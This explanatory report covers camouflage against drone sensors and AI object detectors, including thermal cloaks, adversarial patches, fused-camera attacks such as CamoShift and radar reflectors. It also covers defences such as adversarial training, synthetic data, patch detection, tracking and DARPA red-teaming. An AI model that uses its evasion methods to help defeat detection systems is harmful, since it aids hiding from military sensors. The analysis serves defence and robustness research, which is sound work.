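Thermal cloaks are meant to make the wearer look about as warm as the ground. Insulation slows heat moving from the body to the outer surface, and metallic layers reduce how much heat that surface radiates. According to Euromaidan Press, the Ukrainian version weighs 2.5 kilograms and combines polymers, microfibres and fabrics containing metal particles. Some Russian suits reportedly sold online for $47.

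In 2025, Ukrainian drones filmed Russian soldiers near Lyman who were clearly visible despite their thermal cloaks. Some cloaks looked colder than the terrain, and some soldiers had left their arms, legs or heads uncovered. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British Army colonel, said the equipment "makes them more acquirable than less".

Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops can’t hide from Ukraine’s killer night drones* describes three Russians crossing open ground in Donetsk Oblast under thermal blankets one night in late June 2025. When they heard a drone, they crouched and pulled the blankets tightly over themselves. The blankets appeared as black shapes on the grey and white landscape, and the drone operator took time to aim before dropping grenades on the Russians.

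A Russian manual that circulated afterwards told soldiers to hang the cape in the shade for at least an hour before wearing it, so that it reached air temperature. It also told them to keep the cape from pressing against the body, because the places that touch warm up and glow on a thermal camera. This helps with a cape that starts out too warm. It would not help much with a shiny blanket, which looks cold under a clear sky even when it is at ground temperature.

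Poor material probably explains some of the failures. Trench Art compares a more expensive blanket, which more or less blended into its surroundings, with a cheaper one that showed up as a black square among trees and grass still warm from the day.

The published footage can't show how often the cloaks fail, because Ukrainian units film the soldiers they find. ForUA's *Антитепловізійні плащі й тумани* gave more favourable evidence in November 2026, quoting a Ukrainian battalion commander with the call sign Vais. He said that Russian soldiers near Dobropillia were crossing open ground alone or in pairs without being detected by thermal cameras. Dozens had got between the Ukrainian positions around the town. Vais had little reason to exaggerate how well the enemy's equipment worked, but autumn fog had also made aerial observation harder.

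Vais added that the cloaks warm up as the soldiers walk and become visible to drones. The soldiers then have to stop and hide until the material cools, so an advance can take several days or even a week.

### Trapped heat, movement and time

A cloak can delay the escape of body heat but cannot prevent it. Suppose a soldier gives off 400 watts while walking with a heavy load and 100 watts at rest, and the cloak has three square metres of outer surface. If each square metre loses about 10 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air, the surface eventually becomes 13°C warmer than the air during the march and 3°C warmer during a rest. A loose fit lowers both figures by letting some warm air escape, but the calculation matches Vais's description of soldiers who have to stop and cool down.

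Metallic surfaces make heat build-up worse because they radiate less heat. *Deep-subwavelength multilayered meta-coatings for visible-infrared compatible camouflage* describes a coating that could reduce this build-up. It radiates poorly at the wavelengths thermal cameras use and well between 5 and 8 micrometres, where the air blocks most of the radiation before it reaches a distant camera. Such coatings are still mainly in laboratory research.

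A truck produces far more heat than a soldier. A net or cover over a running engine would have to let the heat out, and the exhaust would remain hot. Covers therefore suit parked vehicles that have cooled, and the crew has to fit them at every stop and remove them before driving on. Dense brush also weakens a vehicle's heat signature, but it does not help a truck driving on a supply road.

A good cover can also fail when the weather changes. The blankets in Donetsk were too cold to match the summer ground, while in winter a small leak of body heat stands out against frost or snow. Lenta.ru's *В Киеве раскрыли преимущество армии России с наступлением холодов* (2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, warned in September 2026 that cold weather would help Russian drones with thermal cameras hit warm targets.

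Both armies still consider covers worth having. Ukrainian volunteers make capes for soldiers who may have to walk for hours or days to reach their positions, according to Cooperativa.cl's *Capas antidrones ayudan a hacer "invisibles" a los soldados ucranianos* (2026). According to Zakharova's *В ВС РФ начали поставлять накидку, защищающую от тепловизоров* (2026), a Russian manufacturer said in October that it had delivered more than 1,000 sets of a new cape with an extra panel for taller soldiers. The panel may have been added because drones filmed soldiers' uncovered legs in 2025. The report gives no test results.

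### Patterns of warm and cold patches

A soldier can wear a pattern of warm-looking and cold-looking surfaces arranged to make a detector fail, instead of trying to match the background. Chen, Zheng and colleagues, most of them at China's National University of Defense Technology, made such patterns from aluminium foil and insulating tape (*AdvDyn*, 2026). They used a program to design an eight-by-six grid for the upper body, with each cell either low in emissivity or at normal body temperature.

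In digital tests on thermal pictures of pedestrians, the pattern hid 81 percent of the people from YOLOv5, the detector it was designed against. Random patches hid 5 percent. The pattern hid only 24 percent of the people from YOLOv8.

The real foil patches hid the wearer in 94 percent of cases indoors, at two to eight metres. They worked less well outdoors, especially in cities, where buildings create a complicated thermal background. Chen and colleagues therefore designed separate patterns for open country and for cities. They also built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes with voltage, so the wearer could switch between patterns. The table shows how often each pattern hid the wearer outdoors, in percent.

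| Pattern | Open country | City |
|---|---|---|
| Foil, general design | 82 | 53 |
| Foil, designed for open country | 91 | 31 |
| Foil, designed for cities | 69 | 80 |
| Switchable panel, open-country pattern | 82 | 42 |
| Switchable panel, city pattern | 69 | 56 |

A foil pattern worked best in the setting it was designed for, and the open-country pattern did badly in the city, which supports the idea of switching patterns. But the actual panel, set to the right pattern each time, scored 82 and 56 percent, hardly better than the general foil patch, which cannot switch. The panel had half as many cells as the foil grid, and each cell's emissivity changed by only 0.32, which probably weakened the pattern.

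Chen and colleagues say the patches behaved consistently beyond 15 metres but give no success rates for those distances. A drone would usually see a soldier from farther away. Thermal cameras also tend to have fewer pixels than daylight cameras, so a grid of foil squares would blur at a shorter distance.

The pattern also depends on high contrast. In the digital tests, black cells hid 82 percent of people, while cells in a shade close to the background hid 35 percent. A foil pattern may therefore make the soldier more conspicuous to a person watching the screen, as vivid paint can in daylight.

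### Fooling daylight and thermal cameras together

Some drones carry both daylight and infrared cameras, and a fused detector combines the two pictures to identify objects. An evader therefore needs one surface that is misleading in both. Huang and colleagues designed patches from a library of about 20 industrial materials, choosing each material for its colour and emissivity. On DroneVehicle, a public collection of paired daylight and infrared drone pictures, the patches defeated five detectors in 64 to 82 percent of cases. In simulated snow, desert and city scenes, they succeeded in 54 to 59 percent of cases.

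All of these tests were digital. Huang and colleagues also calculated the infrared image only from the radiation that the materials emit, leaving out what they reflect. This exaggerates the contrast, because a surface that emits little reflects a lot. For aluminium and ceramic at 15°C, the calculated difference is about 290 watts per square metre. Including reflection reduces it to about 140 under the clear sky assumed above and 40 under the low cloud. On the side of a truck, which mostly reflects ground and trees at nearly its own temperature, the difference could almost disappear.

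A method called CamoShift attacks the way a fused detector combines its pictures. The detector assumes that a truck appears in the same place in both, so that it can match the truck's visible outline with its heat. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, published in September, made the two pictures disagree. Their program proceeds as follows:

1. It designs a patch for the vehicle that resembles rust, dried mud or another ordinary surface.
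2. A second model, trained on paired pictures, predicts how the patch would look in infrared.
3. The program cuts the vehicle out of the infrared picture, fills the hole with invented background and pastes the vehicle back a short distance away.

The detector then combines the visible image of the truck with the thermal image of empty ground, and the thermal image of the truck with the visible image of empty ground. The program limits the shift to between 12 and 48 pixels in each direction, depending on the vehicle's size in the picture, and penalises shifts larger than necessary.

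The table gives mean average precision (mAP), in percent, on DroneVehicle. COMO and C2Former are designed to combine colour and infrared images. The researchers computed the patches against COMO. CDUPatch is an earlier method that uses the relation between a patch's colours and its infrared appearance.

| Detector | No attack | CDUPatch | CamoShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMO | 88 | 43 | 22 |
| C2Former | 91 | 69 | 19 |
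| YOLOv8 | 84 | 61 | 20 |

Most of CamoShift's advantage seems to come from moving the vehicle in the infrared image. The camouflaged patch hid 44 percent of vehicles from COMO without the shift. Adding the shift raised this to 60 percent, and a better balance between attack strength and natural appearance raised it to 64 percent.

Zhu and colleagues moved a truck's heat several metres to one side in software, which no paint or cover can do. They report no physical test. The comparison with CDUPatch is also uneven, because CDUPatch was not allowed to move anything.

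The CamoShift paper describes the shift as the mismatch that arises in moving scenes when the two cameras take their pictures at slightly different times. This mismatch does occur, but it may be too small. CamoShift tries to push the vehicle across a boundary in a grid whose smallest cells are eight pixels wide. A truck travelling at 80 kilometres an hour moves 44 centimetres in a fiftieth of a second, which is about three pixels from 100 metres away with the lens assumed earlier for soldiers. The evader also does not control the cameras' timing.

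A crew could try to imitate the attack by hiding the truck's own heat and towing a heater beside or behind it. This would be awkward, and the heater might attract the drone. CamoShift is better evidence of a weakness in fused detectors than of a method that a truck crew could use. A badly aligned pair of cameras might expose the same weakness by accident.

The best physical result against both cameras at once remains the hand-tailored clothing with squares of aluminium film.

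### Radar pictures and corner reflectors

Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures from radio waves. An aircraft or satellite sends pulses to the side as it moves and records the echoes. A computer combines echoes from many points along the path, as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives a much sharper picture than the real antenna could. Surfaces that return a strong echo look bright, and vehicles usually do because they have smooth metal surfaces that meet at right angles. The radar works at night and its waves can pass through vegetation, so a painted pattern or a cover of branches offers little protection.

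To interfere with radar, an evader has to change the echo. A corner reflector does this cheaply. Its three metal plates, set at right angles, send a pulse back towards its source. Zhang and colleagues at RAND calculate that a reflector one foot wide can produce as strong an echo as an object with a radar cross section of 500 square metres, enough to obscure things near it.

They tested the idea only in simulation. They trained a detector on radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle placed in larger landscapes, then added the calculated echo of a one-foot reflector.

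| Test | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflectors scattered at random | 57% |
| Reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

Reflectors on the vehicles lowered the score by 25 points, while scattered ones had no effect. When the researchers searched for the best positions for three reflectors in a few pictures, placing several close to one vehicle worked best. A crew with only a few reflectors would therefore do better to use them to protect one important vehicle than to spread them over a field.

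The detector also had to name the type of vehicle, so some of the drop may come from vehicles it found but labeled incorrectly.

Retraining restored nearly all of the lost accuracy, but the test images had the same kind of reflector in the same place as the training images. Crews could vary the reflectors' size, number and position. Zhang and colleagues expect that a big enough reflector, or enough small ones, could hide a vehicle completely, but they did not test this.

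The main objection to radar reflectors is that they attract attention. Simple software can find unusually bright spots in radar images without AI, and an analyst who notices one may send a drone with a camera to look. Reflectors might be more useful as decoys, a use the RAND study did not examine.

Electronic transmitters can add noise or false objects to a radar picture, which could fool people as well as software, but they need accurate tracking of the radar. Radar-absorbing paint works without tracking, though Zhang and colleagues consider it too expensive for most ground equipment.

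### What each extra sensor costs

Hiding from different kinds of sensors usually requires different materials, and these can conflict. *Infrared‐Microwave Compatible Stealth Transparent Metasurface With Digital Camouflage and Hybrid Absorption‐Scattering* explains that hiding from infrared sensors generally requires low emissivity, while hiding from radar requires a weak echo. Metal foil has low emissivity but reflects radar strongly, and folds in the foil can act as small corner reflectors. A cover made for several sensors may also work less well against each one. In Stein and colleagues' daylight pictures, multi-spectral covers seemed to interfere with the detector less than foliage did.

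A soldier who uses protection from thermal cameras carries more weight, sweats more and has to stop to cool down. The protection may be unnecessary against a drone such as the standard Hornet, which seems to carry only daylight cameras, but a soldier usually can't tell which kind of camera a drone overhead has.

Extra sensors also have drawbacks for the observer. A thermal camera adds cost and weight to a drone that may fly only once, and a detector that combines two images needs them to be well aligned. Nick Reynolds of RUSI told The Telegraph that thermal cameras were improving and becoming cheaper. *Four times pixels of anything before it* (Mukhina, 2026) describes one that a Ukrainian company is developing. With four times as many pixels and the same field of view, a camera can capture a soldier in the same number of pixels from twice as far away.

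A second sensor can make a drone better or worse at detecting a vehicle, depending on what the drone does when the two sensors disagree. Suppose a truck's paint hides it from the daylight camera on 60 percent of passes and its cover hides it from the thermal camera on 50 percent, independently of each other. If the drone responds when either camera detects the truck, the truck escapes on 30 percent of passes. If the drone responds only when both cameras detect it, the truck escapes on 80 percent, more often than it would from either camera alone.

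Requiring both cameras to agree reduces false alarms. If each camera independently reports a truck on 2 percent of empty stretches of road, a drone that responds to either will raise about 400 false alarms in 10,000 empty stretches, while one that requires both will raise about 4. An observation drone can tolerate 400 if an operator checks each alert. A drone that attacks without confirmation would need the stricter rule, so a crew could avoid attack by hiding from just one of its cameras.

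## Making recognition systems robust to changed appearance

A developer whose detector misses striped trucks can change the detector or change what the drone does with its results. Which change helps depends on why the detector failed. Unfamiliar paint fools a detector because the training pictures contain nothing like it, so training on more varied pictures should help. A pattern computed to fool the detector is harder to defend against, because its designer searched for a weakness that may remain after ordinary retraining.

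### Retraining after new paint appears

The most direct defence is to photograph the new paint, label the pictures and train the detector on them. RAND's Zhang and colleagues compare this with the contest over radio and radar in the Second World War, in which the side that reacted faster gained an advantage. They estimate that developing a response takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours. The time to notice the problem is "highly variable", because it depends on luck and how often people check the system's output.

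These are rough estimates for the US military, and Ukraine may be faster, but they suggest that installing the update seldom causes most of the delay. Suppose developers need 5 days to notice a new pattern, 10 to collect pictures and retrain, and 1 to install the update. The pattern then protects trucks for 16 days, so crews who switch to a new pattern every 32 days are protected half the time. Noticing the pattern after one day instead of five would save four days, while installing the update in an hour would save less than one.

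RAND's Zhang and colleagues argue that an adversarial pattern works only once if the opponent discovers it, because the opponent's developers can then easily train a model against it. They doubt that anyone would keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the opponent found each version within days. A truck is much easier to repaint, especially if the crew chooses the pattern by eye.

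### Adding camouflage to existing photographs

Todd Humphreys expected developers to need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, but not all of them have to be photographs. Stein and colleagues improved their detector's results on camouflaged vehicles without using any real photographs of camouflaged vehicles in training. They used text prompts to have image-editing models add foliage, nets or multi-spectral covers to their 360 training pictures of bare vehicles, producing three edited versions of each, or 1,080 in total.

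They tested two editing models, Qwen and Flux. For comparison, they also drew black bars across the original pictures, which hid parts of the vehicle without looking like camouflage. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) on real photographs. Edited pictures made up a quarter of the training data, except in the last row, where they made up half.

| Training pictures | Bare | All camouflaged | Foliage | Nets | Multi-spectral |
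|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare vehicles only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| With camouflage added by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| With camouflage added by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| With camouflage added by Qwen after extra training | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

Training on Qwen's pictures recovered 13 of the 30 points the detector had lost to camouflage, with no loss on bare vehicles. The black bars recovered 6 points, so nearly half of the gain may have come from training on partly hidden vehicles. Such training is useful because developers can do it before they know what the enemy will put on its vehicles.

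Multi-spectral covers were more difficult. Qwen and Flux had probably been trained on few pictures of them, and their imitations seem to have made the detector slightly worse at recognising real covers, though results varied by several points between training runs. The researchers then trained Qwen on 14 real photographs of such covers, each paired with a copy edited to remove the cover. The new imitations raised the detector's score on multi-spectral covers to 79.8, but it did less well on foliage and nets than with the original Qwen pictures.

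If an editing model can learn a new kind of cover from 14 photographs, it might learn stripes from a few social media pictures of striped trucks. According to Stein and colleagues, a related TNO study, *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), also improved detection after adapting an image generator with as few as eight real photographs per vehicle type. But the pictures in the camouflage study were mostly close-ups from the ground, so the gain might be smaller for a truck 30 pixels long in drone video. That study also did not test computed patterns, and an editor that adds plausible nets and branches is unlikely to produce such a pattern by chance.

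### Random textures and reliance on shape

Developers can also try to train the detector to ignore paint in general. *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) describes one method, domain randomisation. A program places 3D models of cars at random positions and angles, together with unrelated geometric shapes that the detector must learn to ignore. It covers the cars and shapes in random textures, varies the lights and camera position, and pastes the result over a random photograph. A car may be pink in one picture and chequered in the next, so its surface no longer helps to predict the label, and the detector has to rely more on the car's shape.

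*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews such methods for the Dutch and Swedish defence research agencies. It cites a study in which adding many simulated pictures of military vehicles to a small set of real ones improved detection, and making the simulated pictures more varied improved it further.

Another method needs no 3D models. A Fourier transform splits a picture into phase, which carries most of its structure, and amplitude, which is more closely related to its style. The method keeps the phase of one picture and mixes in the amplitude of another, so a truck keeps its edges but takes on some of the other picture's colours and textures.

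Training a detector on simulated pictures of vehicles with varied textures should help it recognize vehicles painted with stripes, swirls or any other pattern that a crew chooses by eye. But simulated pictures differ from real ones, so the detector can learn features that exist only in the simulation. A more awkward problem for an army is that a detector that ignores paint cannot use it to tell army trucks from civilian ones.

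Shape can also be an unreliable cue, because it is hard to make out when the truck is only a few pixels long and because a crew can change it. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues rate shape changes alone as less effective than unrestricted paint, but they found that shape changes combined with simpler paint worked about as well.

### Detectors that take their classes from text

An open-vocabulary detector finds whatever objects a user names, rather than only those on a fixed list of classes. Its developers train it on very large collections of pictures and text, which include trucks of many colours, so unusual paint might reduce its accuracy less.

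The evidence from 2026 is mixed. GroundingDINO, an open-vocabulary detector, lost 30 points to camouflage in Stein and colleagues' test. Its large initial training did not prevent the loss, but the researchers had trained it further on bare vehicles before the test, which may have narrowed what it relied on. They also used GroundingDINO without that extra training to draw boxes around the vehicles in their edited pictures, then corrected missing and false boxes by hand. This suggests it could often find a camouflaged vehicle even when it was difficult to identify the type.

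In Lou and colleagues' vehicle tests, a computed pattern affected GLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, much less than it affected smaller detectors. But the pattern was not designed to fool GLIP, and an enemy could compute one that targets it because the model is public.

Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that even large models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data in specialised fields. They add that models trained on pictures and text learned mainly from colour photographs and may be poorly suited to thermal images.

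### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training addresses computed patterns directly. In each round, a program first alters a training picture in the way that most increases the detector's error. It then adjusts the detector to reduce its error on the altered picture. Written as a formula, the aim is

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ]

Here θ stands for the detector's parameters, x for a training picture, δ for an alteration within set limits, and L for the detector's error.

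The limits on how training images are altered determine what the detector learns to resist. Researchers have mostly used faint noise over the whole picture, which can't be reproduced by painting a truck. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines this noise with stronger alterations in small areas. The method picks a random square on an object, divides it into 64 smaller squares and alters the half of them to which the detector is most sensitive. It leaves about half of the objects without such a patch so that the detector also trains on ordinary ones.

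The method was tested on people, using Faster R-CNN. The table gives average precision in percent. The printed patch was made with Thys and colleagues' method. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothing. In each case, the attacker had full access to the defended detector.

| Defence | Ordinary photographs | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
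| Jedi, which finds and paints over patches | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Adversarial training with faint noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues say it is an open question whether some loss is unavoidable. Training took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for the earlier method. An army could easily provide that much computing power.

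The defense works even better when the attacker does not have the defended model, as will usually be the case in war. Hu and colleagues' natural-looking patch, computed against the ordinary detector, lowered that detector's score to 54 percent, but the PBCAT detector still scored 86 percent. With another patch, the ordinary detector scored 32 percent and the PBCAT detector 91 percent.

These results may not carry over to drones. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO, because their method starts from a network already adversarially trained on a large collection of pictures, and none was available for YOLO. The gain also varied with the detector. On DN-DETR, a newer design, PBCAT raised the score against AdvTexture only to 17 percent. Li and colleagues also tested real clothing and report that the trained detector found the wearer in most frames of four videos, but they give no count.

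They consider digital tests sufficient because patterns usually get weaker when printed. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for caution. The group, which shares several members with the PBCAT team, tested nine defences on people in printed clothes. Against one design, Jedi ranked first of the nine in simulation but fifth with the real clothes, which the researchers attribute to unrealistic rendering.

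That design, which the group had computed with several defences in mind, evaded the detector in more than 60 percent of frames against each of the nine defences. These included the earlier form of adversarial training but not PBCAT. Adversarial training worked much better against clothes designed to fool an undefended detector, reducing the share of frames in which the wearer escaped detection from 96 percent to 5 percent.

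The more worrying finding for drones is that adversarial training, unlike most of the other defences, did not work better as the person moved farther from the camera, probably because it makes a detector worse at finding small objects. A truck 400 metres away looks small to the camera, so an army that uses adversarial training to resist computed patterns could end up with a shorter detection range against plain green trucks.

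Adversarial training may also help against unfamiliar paint. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite a study in which it made an image classifier rely more on shape and less on texture. Random textures are meant to produce the same shift. However, neither clothing study tested adversarial training on vehicles with ordinary paint in unusual colours.

### Swapping or scrambling the model

RAND's Zhang and colleagues considered keeping models in reserve. The developer splits the training pictures into several parts, trains a separate model on each and deploys only one. If the enemy captures that model, the developer replaces it with another, so the enemy no longer has full access to the model in use.

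In their small picture-labelling experiment, training each model on only a third of the pictures did more harm than good. A model trained on all the pictures kept 18 percent accuracy under a black-box attack, while the three models trained on a third each kept only 10 to 12 percent. Less training data would presumably also make each model worse at recognising unfamiliar paint. An army with few pictures therefore gains nothing against either threat by dividing them, unless it has good reason to think the enemy has its model.

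Shuffling the pixels of every picture in a secret way before the model processed it made attacks much less effective. It also lowered the model's accuracy by 20 percent, because shuffling destroys the local patterns that such networks rely on.

Replacing one public detector with another is not a reliable defence. The edited camouflage designed by Fang and colleagues still reduced average precision by at least 47 percent on detectors they had not used to design it.

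### Detecting the pattern instead of the vehicle

A pattern that confuses a vehicle detector may itself be easy to recognise. Van Etten (2022), a researcher at IQT, tested this in two experiments in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*. The first used ten patches from earlier studies, including TNO's aircraft patches. Van Etten pasted them into satellite pictures at random sizes and positions and trained a detector to find them. The detector scored an F1 of 0.999 on new pictures, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of reported patches that are real with the share of real patches that are reported.

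That test was easy because the detector had trained on the same ten patches. For a harder second test, Van Etten computed 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone pictures, trained a patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24.

| What the detector looked for | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Vehicles without patches | 0.55 |
| Vehicles with patches | 0.38 |
| The patches themselves | 0.68 |

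The patches hid vehicles, but the patches themselves were 24 percent easier to find than the bare vehicles. Large, opaque patches hid vehicles best and were also the easiest to find. Most of these patches would therefore help an opponent who runs both detectors.

A patch detector can fail on unfamiliar patches, just as a truck detector can fail on unfamiliar paint. The patch detector almost completely missed two black-and-white patches that were absent from its training set, with F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12. Van Etten suggests that they differed too much from the mostly coloured patches it was trained on. Colour may not be the whole explanation, because the detector found four other patches labelled as grey, also absent from the training set, with F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.89.

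All the patches in both experiments were digital, with sharp edges and no dirt or folds. Patterns that cover a whole surface seem much harder to find. When Tsinghua's Zhang and colleagues tested four sets of clothes, two defences that search for patches gave exactly the same results as no defence on every set, apparently because they never flagged the clothes for removal.

Searching for the pattern is well suited to the zebra stripes, because they are bold and few other vehicles have them. It would be much less suited to a computed pattern that resembles ordinary army camouflage, because the detector would have to distinguish that pattern from the camouflage on every other vehicle.

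### Looking at several image sizes

The remaining defences leave the detector unchanged and combine several of its results or add other evidence. RAND's Zhang and colleagues recommend enlarging and shrinking each picture and running a separate model for each size. They expect a patch that fools one model will almost never fool all of them. They did not test this defence, but scale clearly mattered in their field test, where the printed patches stopped working when the drone flew above about 100 feet.

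Shrinking the picture should work less well against patterns designed for many distances. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* reports that patterns can become less effective at longer range as their detail disappears, and shrinking the picture also removes detail. But the pattern in that study kept a high success rate at every simulated distance because it was designed for a range of distances.

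Processing a picture at extra sizes also takes more computing. Half, normal and double width together contain 5.25 times as many pixels as normal width alone. If that is too much computing, RAND's Zhang and colleagues suggest using a single model that recognises vehicles at the smallest possible size, which forces the evader to use a very large pattern.

Shrinking the image may slightly help a system recognise a truck in unfamiliar paint. Narrow stripes blend into a single colour, which removes the false edges, but the colour is still unusual and the truck takes up fewer pixels.

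### Gathering evidence over many frames

A drone can combine scores from several frames before deciding what an object is. The repainted truck in the first section's example scored 0.40, 0.55, 0.46, 0.38 and 0.52, and a threshold of 0.50 discarded three of those five boxes. If the software keeps weak boxes for a while and averages the scores along the truck's path, it gets 0.46. A threshold of, say, 0.42 on the average would then accept the truck and reject a shadow that scores 0.60 in one frame and 0.10 in the other four, since the shadow averages 0.20.

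Averaging scores across frames removes brief false alarms, but not those caused by a shed that looks somewhat like a truck in every frame. It helps detect a real truck only if the truck's score varies or stays moderately high. If a computed pattern keeps the score near zero throughout, averaging won't reveal the truck, so RAND's estimate of one detection every 3.3 seconds depends heavily on errors being independent.

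The software must also keep its record of an object when the object's label changes. RAND's Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. In the last 5.6 seconds before the collision, the car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times. Each change erased the record of earlier movement, so the software could not predict that the pedestrian and the car would cross paths. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions, and US accident investigators reported that the new version would have prevented the collision.

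Paint that makes a detector alternate between "truck" and "bus" could exploit the same fault. It would have much less effect on a tracker that first records that a vehicle is present and treats the label as a separate, uncertain property.

### Other sensors and the surroundings

A printed pattern does not change a vehicle's radar echo, so RAND's Zhang and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensor. They warn against a simple majority vote, because several sensors can fail at once. Suppose radar finds a truck on 90 percent of passes, a daylight camera finds it on 40 percent because of its paint, and a thermal camera on 50 percent because of its cover. If the sensors fail independently, at least two find the truck on 65 percent of passes, so a majority vote does worse than radar alone.

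They propose that the software keep a running list of objects and match new detections from every sensor to it. The software could then give more weight to whichever sensor is more reliable in the current conditions. They base this recommendation on reasoning and the Uber case, and did not measure how well a combined system resists camouflage.

An object's surroundings can provide more evidence without extra hardware. An object moving along a supply road at 60 kilometres an hour, 50 metres behind a known army truck, is probably a vehicle whatever its colour. In the first section's example, the repainted truck had a total of −0.4 and a score of 0.40. If its place in the convoy adds 1.5 to the total, the score rises to 0.75. Surroundings can also lower a score. If a motionless shed in a field scores 0.36 and its surroundings subtract 1.5 from its total, the score falls to 0.11.

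Context helps the software recognize a truck despite unusual paint or a computed pattern, because neither changes where the truck is or how it moves. But context isn't always enough. If a pattern has lowered the score to 0.02, the same bonus raises it only to 0.08. The software would then need another way to detect the truck, such as a program that marks anything moving relative to the ground.

Adding context after detection is probably safer than letting the detector learn it, because a detector trained mostly on tanks in fields may miss one in a street. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe a common remedy, in which developers assemble training pictures from pieces of several others to weaken the link between objects and their usual backgrounds. Context is also weak evidence of who owns a vehicle. A civilian bus between two army trucks gets the same increase in its score as a third army truck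 would.

### Human review and the cost of false alarms

Analysts who review only the software's alerts can dismiss false alarms, but they never see the trucks it missed. This kind of review therefore doesn't help against unusual paint or computed patterns, so RAND's Zhang and colleagues recommend that people also look for signs that the software is failing.

Analysts will notice a new pattern sooner if it is common. Suppose software searches 1,000 hours of video a day and analysts watch 10 of those hours, chosen at random. If a striped truck that the software missed appears once in every 5 hours of video, the analysts will see about two on the first day. If one appears every 200 hours, they will wait 20 days on average to see it. They could shorten the wait by choosing video in which models working at different image sizes disagree, since a patch that works at only one size would cause the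 models to disagree.

Lowering a system's threshold to catch every odd object will raise too many false alarms. If a sensitive setting produces 30 false alerts per flight hour and an operator needs 10 seconds for each, one drone takes up five minutes of every hour. Twelve drones would take up all of the operator's time.

The enemy can deliberately make this worse by using decoys. RAND's Zhang and colleagues note that decoys can waste analysts' time until the analysts have to ignore the software. They add that decoys give the defender examples for retraining, so a decoy that fools the software many times may not do so for long.

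The objection applies less to better training, which need not lower the threshold. Stein and colleagues' detector improved on camouflaged vehicles without getting worse on bare ones. But their test pictures contained vehicles, so the result does not show how often the retrained detector would report a truck on an empty road or mistake a bush for a vehicle covered in branches. An army would need to measure that on many hours of ordinary traffic, especially since Branka Marijan has warned about civilian vehicles that happen to resemble the pattern.

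A sensible compromise is to use a sensitive setting for observation drones and a stricter one for drones that attack without confirmation, though the stricter setting will miss more trucks with unusual paint.

### DARPA's programmes on deceiving military AI

The Pentagon's research agency has funded work on both defence and attack. In 2019 it announced Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to develop defences that would work against broad classes of attack. Researchers had tended to build a defence against one known attack, and another attack would then defeat it. GARD also produced shared tools for testing defences, including a platform called Armory.

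DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whole systems in conditions closer to combat. The programme's web page, *SABER*, states that nobody has practically demonstrated the known attacks in operational settings, so the risks to battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would in order to expose its weaknesses. The red team's targets are ground vehicles and aircraft with autonomous functions that the US military could deploy within one to three years.

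DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme built around repeated field exercises. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, after four months of planning, the teams spend nine months on exercises with unmanned ground vehicles. They first measure how the attackers and defenders perform, then improve the attacks from one exercise to the next. They repeat the process with drones and finish by writing down the methods that worked.

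The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the training data or the data links between parts of the system. A paint scheme that fails alone might succeed when the enemy is also jamming a sensor or degrading the video.

SABER had apparently published no results by late 2026, which is unsurprising given how recently the work began. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests and would run until 2028. Even then, DARPA may keep the most useful findings secret, since a list of attacks that work against American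 drones would also help anyone trying to hide from them.

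## Limits set by the law of war and by friendly forces

The law of war lets soldiers hide from an enemy's software, just as it lets them hide from human observers, but it limits what they may pretend to be. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to wars between states. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not, but its own law makes perfidy a crime.

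### Ruses, perfidy and protected emblems

Article 37 of the protocol permits ruses of war, which mislead an enemy without breaking another rule or exploiting the enemy's respect for the law. It lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. It also prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means "inviting the confidence of an adversary" that the law entitles them to protection or obliges them to give it, with the intent to betray that confidence. Examples include pretending to surrender, be wounded or be a civilian.

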